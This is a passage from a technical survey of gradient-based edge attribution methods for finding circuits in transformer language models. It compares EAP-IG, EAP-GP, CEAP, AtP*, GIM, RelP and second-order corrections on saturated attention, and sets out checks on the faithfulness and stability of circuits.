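Suppose the output is 3σ(d) + v, where d is the score difference in the two-token head and v is information that reaches the output by another route. On the clean prompt d = 8 and v = 2, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. The gradient at the start is 0.001 for d and 1 for v, so the first step changes v by almost exactly 1 and leaves d near 8. Later steps do the same, so the head stays saturated throughout. The path lowers v to 1, 0, −1 and −2, where the output is below its corrupted value, and then raises v back to −1.

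| | Score for d | Score for v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of resetting each variable | 1.499 | 2 | 3.499 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 0.900 | 2 | 2.900 |
| EAP-GP with five steps | 0.008 | 2 | 2.008 |

In this example, EAP-GP gives the saturated head the same score as a single clean gradient does, and EAP-IG does much better. A real model outputs many logits instead of one number, so matching the corrupted output might eventually require the head to change its attention. The example shows that following the gradient doesn't always escape saturation, but it doesn't show how often this failure occurs.

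### Completeness and cost

On a curved path, completeness requires multiplying each gradient by the movement on that step, as IG² does. Zhang and colleagues include this factor in their general definition of a path attribution, but they compute their edge score with the same shortcut as EAP-IG, multiplying the average gradient by the total difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

EAP-GP doesn't satisfy completeness even for edges leaving the embeddings, where EAP-IG does. You therefore can't use the sum of EAP-GP's scores to check whether the path was long enough or the steps were fine enough.

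On the John and Mary task, EAP took 12.6 seconds, EAP-IG 49.7 and EAP-GP 232.5. The ratio was similar on the greater-than task. Part of EAP-GP's extra time goes on building the path, which takes another forward and backward pass per step, and the steps must run in sequence. The formula is written for a single edge, and following it literally would take a separate path for each of the 157 node outputs in GPT-2 Small. EAP-GP took less than five times as long as EAP-IG, which suggests that the program shares one path among many edges.

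EAP-IG could use more than 20 steps for the same computation, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Given the step counts Hanna and colleagues tried, extra steps probably wouldn't explain the gain on indirect object identification, but they might help on subject–verb agreement or hypernymy.

### Results on GPT-2

EAP-GP's reported results are better than its derivation would suggest. The table shows the faithfulness, in per cent, of circuits that keep about 812 of GPT-2 Small's edges (2.5 per cent).

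| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 56.9 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 75.9 | 84.6 | 96.1 |
| Gender bias | 90.1 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Capital and country | 60.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Hypernymy | 45.6 | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| Greater-than | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The headline gain of "up to 17.7%" is a lead of nearly 18 percentage points on indirect object identification. That gain is not typical, and EAP-GP had a larger lead of 23 points on subject–verb agreement for circuits with 1 or 1.3 per cent of the edges. At those sizes, it was slightly behind EAP-IG on indirect object identification. Across all six tasks and seven circuit sizes, EAP-GP did better in 34 of 42 comparisons.

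The figures for greater-than are inconsistent. In the timing comparison, EAP-GP scores 99.8 per cent and EAP-IG 97.6 per cent at the size shown above, but in the full results EAP-IG scores half a point higher than EAP-GP. A gap of one or two points is therefore little evidence that either method is better.

Results on larger models were mixed. In GPT-2 XL, EAP-GP's gain over EAP-IG on indirect object identification never reached 3 points, and EAP-IG was ahead at two of the seven circuit sizes. On hypernymy, EAP-GP was clearly ahead, scoring 74.7 per cent against EAP-IG's 60.5 per cent at the smallest circuit size.

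Zhang and colleagues also compared the circuits found in GPT-2 Small with ones earlier researchers had found by hand. EAP-GP matched the known greater-than circuit better than the other methods, but had no clear advantage on indirect object identification. They didn't compare EAP-GP's scores with the effects of patching individual edges. The results are evidence that EAP-GP found more faithful circuits in these experiments, but not that it estimated each edge's influence better or that avoiding saturated attention caused the improvement.

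Scoring the same path with each gradient multiplied by its own step would help identify the cause. Testing the query and key edges of saturated heads separately would also help.

### Attempts to reproduce the gains

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tried EAP-GP while comparing an ordinary GPT-2 Small with one trained to resist adversarial changes to its embeddings. Elimadi built circuits of many sizes from 200 prompts per task and measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against the number of edges, on a logarithmic scale for edges.

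On indirect object identification, the area for the ordinary model was 0.87 with EAP-IG and −0.97 with EAP-GP. For the adversarially trained model, the areas were 0.60 and −0.70. A negative area means the circuits did worse than the fully corrupted model, on balance across the sizes tested. EAP-IG also did better on the greater-than task in both models. Selecting edges with a greedy search that keeps the circuit connected didn't change the ranking.

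This is a poor result for EAP-GP, but not a decisive one. Elimadi had no public code, used a single path for all edges and couldn't rule out a bug. Elimadi also corrupted the prompts by swapping the two names, while Zhang and colleagues replaced one of them with a third name. A swap is more likely to move a head's attention from one name to the other.

In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) wrote another version for their circuit-analysis library. This version takes steps of length 1 from the clean embeddings. In GPT-2 Small, they scored whole components instead of edges and tested the resulting circuits on indirect object identification in three ways.

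| Method | Recovery by patching | Faithfulness with other components set to zero | Share of known heads found | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.600 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.600 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 140 |

All three methods reached the maximum on the patching test, so it can't distinguish them. EAP-GP found one more of the 15 known heads, but its circuit depended much more on the components outside it. The scores estimate the effect of giving those components corrupted values, which is a different intervention from setting them to zero. Seth and colleagues used one random seed and didn't intend the experiment as a general ranking.

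Neither study reproduced the large gain on indirect object identification, but neither followed the original experiment closely enough to refute it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) nevertheless lists EAP-GP alongside EAP-IG as a method that improves edge score estimates.

### Weighting gradients by the activation's movement

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, which keeps EAP-IG's straight path but weights the gradients along it differently. CEAP scores edges by conductance, so a gradient gets almost no weight where the edge's activation has stopped changing.

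Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always gives the larger absolute score to the branch whose patching changes the output more. EAP-IG can rank the branches in the wrong order. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact, and conductance doesn't remove cancellation between activations that both change. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the scores would still be 3 and −3.

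They tested CEAP with two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification and greater-than. For each task, they ran the method on four samples of 1,000 prompts and measured how many edges the circuits shared. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful.

Arora and colleagues found this comparison missing from benchmarks. It suggests that EAP-IG's uneven weighting makes the choice of edges less stable but isn't the main limit on faithfulness, at least on these three tasks. CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG and has a clearer meaning than EAP-GP, so it is the better first choice when flat stretches of the path seem to be distorting the scores.

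## Checking the scores before relying on them

Even when the completeness gap is small, individual scores can be wrong, and a ranking that holds for one set of prompts may not hold for another. The checks below are ordered from least to most work, so a failure early on can make the later ones unnecessary.

### Plot the output and the gradient along the path

An IG run already computes the output and the gradient at every point on the path, so plotting them takes no further passes. For a head that may be saturated, the gradient norm to plot is the one at that head's query and key inputs, because the norm for the whole model can stay high while one head's gradient vanishes.

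| Pattern in the plot | Probable cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The output jumps between neighbouring points | A steep stretch lies between them | Add steps until several points fall on the rise |
| The output is flat and the gradient is close to zero | Saturation | None for exact IG; for EAP-IG, compare with conductance |
| The output is flat but the gradient is large | Gradients that cancel | Reset the top-scoring variables one at a time |
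| The output is almost the same at both ends | The corruption does not change the behaviour | Choose another corrupted prompt |

Plotting only one of the curves can mislead. If the score difference in the two-token head goes from −30 to 30 in five steps, no sampled gradient exceeds 0.0025, so the gradient curve looks flat. The problem is visible in the output curve, where the weight on A jumps from 0.002 to 0.998 between two consecutive points.

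The gradient curve distinguishes saturation from cancellation. In the earlier example with 3(x₁ − x₂), the output stops rising after a quarter of the path, but the gradient norm falls only from 5.8 to 4.2. In the two-token head with a path from 0 to 8, the gradient almost vanishes.

### Patch the top scores and a sample of the rest

Patching the 50 highest-scoring edges one at a time takes 50 forward passes per pair of prompts, plus the runs that store the activations. Since this cannot catch underestimates, a random sample of other edges is also worth patching, as are the query and key edges of any head that puts nearly all its weight on one token. A reliability score based on second derivatives can help identify other edges to check.

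Plotting each score against the measured effect shows where the two disagree. A large effect with a tiny score indicates saturation. A large score with almost no effect often means that another part can do the same job, in which case patching both together should have a large effect. Redundancy inside an attention pattern can mislead patching too. Opposite signs are the most serious failure, because the score then misstates whether a part helps or hinders the answer. EAP-IG scores won't match the effects exactly even with many steps, because the path moves every component at once.

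Attribution patching, which relies on a single gradient, can fail this check. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five transformers with 104,448 parameters each to track nested brackets. McCann replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over the dataset, measured the change in the loss, and compared it with the change that attribution patching predicted. Across ten components, the correlations between predicted and measured changes in the five models were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. In Pythia-70M, the correlation across six layers was 0.05, and the predictions were 10 to 100 times too small.

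McCann's explanation is that a fully trained model sits near a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is small and mostly noise. For a component that ends in a linear map, a = Wh + c, the argument can be made exact. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to a. At a minimum, the gradients for the weights W and the bias c average to zero over the training data, which means that g hᵀ and g both average to zero. The average of g · a is then zero, and so is the average of g multiplied by the mean of a. Attribution patching therefore predicts that replacing a with its mean has no effect, however important the component is. (McCann's small models have no biases, so for them this covers replacement with zero but not with the mean.)

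This failure arises because the output is the training loss, and it doesn't depend on attention. The argument doesn't apply when the output is a logit difference on chosen prompts, because training does not minimise that difference.

McCann switched to IG, moving one component at a time from its average to its actual value in 32 steps. The correlation rose above 0.9995 in the small models and to 0.98 in Pythia-70M. But completeness guarantees this agreement, so the test checks only the numerical integration, and McCann calls it tautological. The experiment is a good reason to be cautious about single gradients, though it covered only very small models, with six to ten components per correlation. It provides no evidence about EAP-IG, whose components share one path.

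### Test the circuit at several sizes

Faithfulness can depend heavily on the chosen circuit size, which a single figure doesn't show. Building circuits at about ten sizes and plotting faithfulness against the number of edges makes this visible. Ideally the curve rises and then levels off near 1. A sudden jump means one edge matters a great deal, so a slightly different ranking could miss it. Values above 1 suggest the circuit omits components that normally work against the answer.

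Large swings in faithfulness may come from its formula, which divides by the gap between the full model's performance on clean and corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 Small's agreement task this gap is 0.32, so an error of 0.03 in the circuit's performance changes its faithfulness by 0.09. With a gap of 0.02, the same error would change it by 1.5. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, saw such swings on the greater-than task in Pythia-160M. Their normalised scores should have stayed between 0 and 1 but went above 1.5 or below −0.5 for every method, and random rankings varied about as widely. They attribute this to a small gap between the two reference values. Reporting the performance figures before division makes such cases easy to spot.

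### How the ablation changes the result

The result of a faithfulness test also depends on how the test disables the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices that such a test involves, including whether to replace nodes or edges, which values to insert, and at which token positions. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

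They then retested a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for John and Mary sentences. The original test replaced nodes with their average activations and recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Replacing edges instead gave substantially higher figures. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages gave lower figures, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Replacing activations at every position, instead of leaving the positions named in the circuit intact, also lowered the result. The version closest to the circuit's description, which replaced edges at specific positions, recovered a median of well above 100 per cent.

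The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 83 per cent, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 238 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, some of which had figures in the tens of thousands of per cent.

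In some cases the type of ablation determines which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries positional information that the model needs but that is the same for every input. The circuit can omit this edge if ablation replaces its activation with one from another input, since nothing changes, but must include it if ablation sets the activation to zero, which destroys the information. Three circuit-finding methods recovered the known circuit perfectly once the test and the method used the same kind of ablation.

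For a saturated head, the ablation can determine whether the test detects missing query and key edges. Suppose a circuit includes the two-token head and its value edges but omits the key edges that produce the whole score difference. As in the earlier example, the score difference is 8 on 90 per cent of prompts and −8 on the rest, and full attention to A adds 3 to the logit difference.

| Replacement for the missing key edges | Score difference | Logit difference on a prompt where the head should attend to A |
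|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 8 | 2.999 |
| Average over the dataset | 6.4 | 2.995 |
| Zero | 0 | 1.500 |
| Corrupted prompt on which the head attends to B | −8 | 0.001 |

When the test replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit looks almost perfect on nine prompts in ten, even though nothing in it determines where the head attends. On the remaining prompts, the head attends to the wrong token. Plotting faithfulness for individual prompts would reveal this, and so would repeating the test with matched corrupted prompts.

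### Why the measures disagree

Score accuracy, overlap between rankings and faithfulness measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose three edges carry the signals h₁, h₂ and w, each equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is

F = min(h₁ + h₂, 1) + 0.1w

| Edge | Effect of patching it alone | IG | Faithfulness of a circuit with only this edge |
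|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| w | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The edge w has the largest true patching effect, but a circuit with w alone is almost useless. As with the duplicate heads, IG's shared credit leads to a much better circuit. If two researchers each keep one edge, one could end up with h₁ and the other with h₂. Their circuits would be equally faithful but share no edges.

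The right measure depends on the claim. Claims about a single edge's effect need accurate estimates of patching effects, while claims that a small circuit reproduces the behaviour need faithfulness. Claiming to have found *the* circuit also requires that other reasonable analyses find roughly the same edges.

### Repeat the analysis with resampled prompts

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that varies with the sample of prompts. They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using the indirect object, agreement and greater-than tasks. To measure the variation, they drew new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats (the bootstrap), generated new prompts, and paraphrased existing ones.

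They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 16 have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. The figures below are averages over the five model-task combinations for which they report all three kinds of change.

| Change to the prompts | Share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree | Average Jaccard index |
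|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The paper's summary gives indices of 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80, but it includes the agreement task only for the bootstrap and the new prompts. The paper concludes that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a bootstrap imitates drawing a fresh sample of the same size and so should give about the same variation as new prompts. For the indirect object task, the experiments used both an existing dataset and a separate prompt generator, and differences between the two sets of prompts probably account for part of the gap.

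The circuits were also very small. The search began with 30 edges and grew only until a path connected the input to the output. On the agreement task, GPT-2 Small's circuit was a single edge, which explains its perfect index of 1.00. On the indirect-object task, the instruction-tuned Llama's bootstrapped circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts. The results show that tiny, often unfaithful circuits are unstable, but not how stable a faithful circuit of several hundred edges would be.

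Méloux and colleagues patched the edges of GPT-2 Small exactly and found that an edge's true effect varies a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. The standard deviation of plain EAP scores often exceeded the mean, so the gradient estimate added noise. They did not make this comparison for EAP-IG.

Averaging over prompts reduces the noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. That is small enough to tell an important edge from one half as strong, but edges with nearly equal scores can still change order from one sample to the next, so those near the cutoff can move across it.

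Bootstrapping EAP-IG scores takes little compute because each prompt's scores don't depend on the other prompts. A program can store the scores once and resample them, and they take up about 13 megabytes for 100 prompts and GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges. Only the faithfulness tests need new passes through the model.

### Change the settings and the corruption

Analysis settings can matter as much as the sample. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues found a 10-edge EAP-IG circuit when they took the median score over prompts and used corrupted activations. When they summed the scores and used average activations, they found a 28-edge circuit. The two circuits shared only three edges, but each disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts.

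Varying several settings at once in GPT-2 Small produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task, which together used only 464 different edges. About half of those edges appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and only a handful appeared in more than 80 per cent. One of the five most frequent edges supplied a head's query. These frequencies suggest that a small set of edges is stable while the others vary with the settings. Reporting how often each edge appears shows this pattern, whereas an index that counts every edge equally doesn't.

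They also corrupted prompts by adding random noise of different strengths to the embeddings. The circuits found in GPT-2 Small changed with the noise strength, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Saturated heads could contribute to this change, since weak noise leaves their attention where it was and strong noise can redirect it, but the experiment did not test this. As a separate check, doubling the number of integration steps should leave the ranking unchanged.

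Another option is to compare the ranking with one from the method introduced in *Beyond Patching*, which needs no corrupted prompt. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for 100 prompts with five paraphrases each, averages over the paraphrases, and looks for directions that the prompts share. A head scores highly if it accounts for much of those shared directions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the method consistent because it is meant to be stable across wordings and to allow comparisons between tasks.

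The tests covered twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The new method ranked heads about as well as EAP-IG on most tasks in GPT-2 Small and on six in Pythia-160M. For indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, the ten highest-ranked heads under each method were all among the 26 in the hand-built circuit. Over the whole ranking, the new method's average precision was 0.69, against 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP and its variants. Agreement on the highest-ranked heads is useful evidence that their scores don't depend on one choice of corruption, but the new method would be a poor replacement for EAP in finding the rest of the circuit.

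The gradients for paraphrased prompts also indicate where paraphrasing matters most. In the indirect-object task, gradients for paraphrases of one prompt were 0.57 times as far apart as the average gradients of different prompts. Across tasks, this ratio ranged from 0.13 for simple agreement to 0.81 for naming the colours of objects.

### Compare the circuit with those for other tasks

A circuit can be faithful and stable because it contains components that the model uses for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that include addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it uses EAP-IG to select the top 10 per cent of either components (heads and MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons. The circuit for a task consists of the units selected for at least half of its examples.

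| | Components | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Component circuits were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. Neuron circuits showed the opposite pattern, and SAE features in Gemma-2 2B behaved much like neurons. The paper notes that components shared across tasks need not be a flaw in the method, because models may reuse the same operations.

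The circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same task, component circuits from EAP-IG and from RelP, which needs only one backward pass, had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

These figures are weak evidence about attention in particular. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 17 components shared by all six tasks were 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text token. Overall overlap can therefore be high even when the scores for attention are unstable. Anyone making a claim about saturated heads should calculate the overlap separately for query and key edges.

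### What to disclose

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also recommend justifying the settings and showing how the circuit changes with the corruption. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8. Two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges to reach that. In their bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit passed.

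Together with the earlier checks, this gives a short list of what a published attribution should include:

- the output, the quantity varied, the baseline and an example pair of prompts
- the path, the number and position of the steps, and the completeness gap if the method has one
- the rule for combining scores across prompts and positions, and for selecting the circuit
- patching effects for the top scores and for a random sample of the others
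- faithfulness at several sizes, with the ablation method, the figures before division and the spread across prompts
- the number of prompts, the bootstrap results, and the effect of other corruptions and twice as many steps
- the damage to the task from removing another task's circuit of the same size

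## Other repairs for saturated attention and how they compare

AtP*, GIM and RelP use a single backward pass and change how it treats the softmax, instead of averaging gradients along a path. The Hessian correction also avoids path averaging, but it adds second derivatives to the estimate. EAP-GP still averages gradients but changes the path. Some of these methods estimate the effect of changing one part alone and others estimate the effect of changing several parts together, so their ranking can depend on which effect a comparison measures.

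### AtP*: recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues built AtP* by making two changes to attribution patching. The first applies when the patched activation is a query or a key. For queries, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the keys and the attention weights p, and run backward to get g_k, the gradient of the output with respect to the weight on token k.
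3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the patched weights p′.
4. Estimate the effect as Σ_k g_k (p′_k − p_k).

The linear approximation now applies only to the part of the model after the attention weights. Suppose the corrupted query reduces the score difference in the two-token head from 8 to 0. The weight on A falls by 0.4997 and the gradient with respect to that weight is 3, so the estimated effect is −1.499. This equals the true effect if everything after the head is linear.

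Keys take more work, because many later tokens read the same key. Recomputing every softmax for every key would take time proportional to T³ for a prompt of T tokens. But a new key changes only one score per query, and the weights on the other tokens all grow or shrink by the same factor. If the weight on token t moves from p_t to p′_t, the estimate for that query is

(p′_t − p_t) × (g_t − Σ_k p_k g_k) / (1 − p_t)

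The sum over k is the same for every key, so the time grows only as T². Kramár and colleagues estimate that the extra work for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

AtP* computes the exact softmax only for patches to the query or key itself. If an early MLP influences a head through its keys, AtP* still scores the MLP with an ordinary gradient, which nearly vanishes as it passes through the saturated softmax. AtP* can therefore show that a saturated head's query matters but fail to show which earlier component shaped it.

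The second change, GradDrop, deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 0.8 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is zero. GradDrop zeroes the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1, and the average is 0.09. The component no longer looks irrelevant, but the method needs an extra backward pass for every layer.

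GradDrop corrected three striking misses among MLP nodes. Two of these nodes had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so this cancellation cannot explain why it was missed.

Kramár and colleagues use AtP* as a filter before activation patching. They patch the highest-ranked nodes one at a time, then patch random subsets of the remaining nodes to put a statistical bound on how large any missed effect could be.

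### GIM: allowing for redundant attention

Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) for heads whose attended tokens carry the same information. For example, if a head's scores are 8, 8 and 0 and the values it reads are 1, 1 and 0, the first two tokens each get a weight of 0.4999 and the output is 0.9998.

Lowering the first score to 0 shifts its weight to the second token, and the output falls by only 0.0002. Lowering both scores to 0 reduces the output to 0.6667, a fall of 0.333. If the path raises both scores together from zero, IG splits this change equally and gives each score 0.167. When only one score moves along the path, IG gives that score 0.0002. The single gradient times the score difference of 8 gives 0.0007.

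GIM tries to get closer to the joint effect with one backward pass. The forward pass stays the same. On the way back, the program divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before computing the softmax derivative. The scores become 4, 4 and 0, and the third token's weight rises from 0.0002 to 0.009. The first two tokens now compete noticeably with a token that carries different information, so their gradients no longer cancel almost completely. The estimate for each rises to 0.036. (Differentiating a softmax at temperature 2 also brings in a factor of one half. Keeping that factor would make the estimate 0.018.)

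Softening the softmax also helps with ordinary saturation, but it fails when the score difference is large enough. When the difference in the two-token head rises from 0 to 8, the true change is 0.4997. The softened gradient gives 0.141 and the ordinary gradient gives 0.003. When the difference rises to 16, the softened gradient gives 0.005, which is about 90 times too small. A fixed temperature only moves the flat region further out, whereas a path from zero always crosses the steep part.

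If the corrupted prompt lowers only one of the two redundant scores, 0.0002 is correct and GIM's estimate is far too high. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed every perturbation would affect all the interacting scores, and that this may be wrong for some inputs and models.

GIM makes two other changes to the backward pass. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues explain the halving with a score equal to the product of a query 4X and a key 5X. At X = 3 the score is 180, but the gradient is 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, twice the score. IG gives 180 without a special rule, because the gradient averages 60 along the path from 0 to 3. For a component that feeds only the query, the ordinary gradient is already right, so halving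 it makes the attribution too small.

Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to see what each contributes, and scored input tokens in five models on six datasets. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction worsens when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how much it worsens when only those tokens remain. The figures are averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

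| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softened softmax | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without constant normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softened softmax contributes by far the least of GIM's components. GIM's good results on input tokens are therefore weak evidence that saturated or redundant attention was the main problem there. Edin and colleagues expect the findings to carry over to circuits, which use the same gradients, but they did not run the comparison on them.

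They did find redundant attention in every input. They searched the most influential 1 per cent of attention weights for cases where several tokens had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal gradients. An input had 65 to 1,200 such cases on average, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, lowering the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of lowering each one alone.

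### RelP: freezing the attention weights

RelP, short for relevance patching, avoids the softmax altogether. It multiplies activation differences by a coefficient, as attribution patching does, but computes the coefficient with modified rules:

- attention weights stay fixed at their clean values, so only the head's values carry any signal
- the divisor in each normalisation step stays fixed
- in an activation function of the form x · s(x), the factor s(x) stays fixed
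- the gradient is halved where a gated MLP multiplies two signals together

The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *RelP* compares the method's scores with those from activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the two names swap roles. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. *RelP* doesn't score queries or keys. Because all the rules change at once, the comparison also doesn't show which ones helped.

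Arora and colleagues prove that these rules give completeness without integration when the baseline is zero. The proof does not extend to a baseline taken from a corrupted prompt. If the two prompts differ only in the query of the two-token head, the logit difference changes by 1.499, but RelP assigns the query an attribution of zero because it freezes the attention weights.

### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

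Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If g is the gradient at the starting activation a, δ the change made by the patch and H the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

A program can compute the vector Hδ without building H. It computes g, takes the dot product with δ, and differentiates the result. This takes one forward pass and two backward passes.

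The second-order correction helps little at a saturated starting point, because the curvature there is almost as small as the gradient. When the score difference in the two-token head falls from 8 to 0, the gradient term is −0.0027 and the second-order term is −0.0107. Their sum, −0.013, is still 37 times smaller than the actual change.

Splitting the patch into K smaller steps solves this problem. The multi-step version applies the same correction at each intermediate activation:

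Σ_k [ g_k · δ/K + δᵀH_kδ / (2K²) ], with g_k and H_k taken at a + (k − 1)δ/K, for k = 1 to K

With five steps, the estimate for the two-token head is −0.476, which is within 5 per cent of the true change, but the gradients at those five points give −0.300 on their own.

As K grows, the sum in the multi-step correction approaches the path integral that IG would compute if only that component moved, so the correction is essentially another way to compute that integral. Its error shrinks as 1/K², as does the midpoint rule's, but the midpoint rule is more accurate here and needs no second derivatives.

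Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, which is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. It is 4.0 for the saturated two-token head, well above their suggested warning level of 0.3, so it can detect saturation even where the one-step correction can't repair it. The reliability score fails for the redundant head, where it is only 0.0007 although the gradient estimate for one score is four times the true effect. It fails because the second derivative happens to be almost zero there and the error comes from higher-order terms.

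In Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89 per cent of the estimates with errors above 50 per cent. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, and about a third of these warnings were correct. In GPT-2 Small, one useful warning was for a head that detects repeated names. The head ranked 7th by its true effect of 0.765, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

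Zhang and Wang recommend scoring every component, flagging the unreliable ones and correcting only those. However, the reliability score and the one-step correction both need the product Hδ, so once a component has been scored, its correction is already available. Selecting components therefore saves computation only if the flagged ones then get the multi-step correction or activation patching.

Running all components in one batch, as they suggest for large models, also changes what the correction measures. The correction for component i becomes δ_i · (Hδ)_i, which includes its interactions with every other component. A correction for patching component i alone would use only that component's own block of H.

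### The methods on two small heads

The table gives each method's estimate of the fall in the head's output, for the two-token head and for one of the redundant scores in the three-token head. The two-token head has a score difference of 8 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and we take its output to be the weight on A.

| Method | Two-token head | One redundant score |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of making this change alone | 0.4997 | 0.0002 |
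| Single gradient | 0.003 | 0.0007 |
| AtP* | 0.4997 | 0.0002 |
| GIM's softened softmax | 0.141 | 0.036 |
| RelP | 0 | 0 |
| Hessian correction, one step | 0.013 | 0.0007 |
| Hessian correction, five steps | 0.476 | 0.0002 |
| IG, moving this part alone | 0.4997 | 0.0002 |
| IG, moving both redundant scores | n/a | 0.167 |

AtP* handles saturation best for the computation it needs, but it reproduces activation patching's results so closely that it also misses redundancy, as patching does. Only GIM and IG on a joint path give the redundant score substantial credit.

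### Results on a circuit benchmark

*MIB* provides a common test for circuits, with four tasks and five models. The tasks include completing John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and science questions from a dataset called ARC. The benchmark builds circuits of many sizes from each method's scores and summarises their faithfulness in two ways:

- the circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better
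- the circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better

The same circuits can score well on CPR and badly on CMD. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 2 at every size, its CPR would be 2, which looks excellent, but its CMD would be 1, which is worse than random. This is because CPR rewards a method for leaving out edges that work against the right answer, while CMD rewards it for reproducing the full model's behaviour.

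The table shows CPR in the six settings reported by both Edin et al. and Zhang and Wang. The Hessian column comes from Zhang and Wang, and the rest from Edin et al. Where both teams ran EAP or EAP-IG, their scores agree to within 0.1, except in the last row, where Zhang and Wang report 1.43 for EAP.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Exact patching of each edge | Hessian correction, five steps | GIM |
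|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, John and Mary | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
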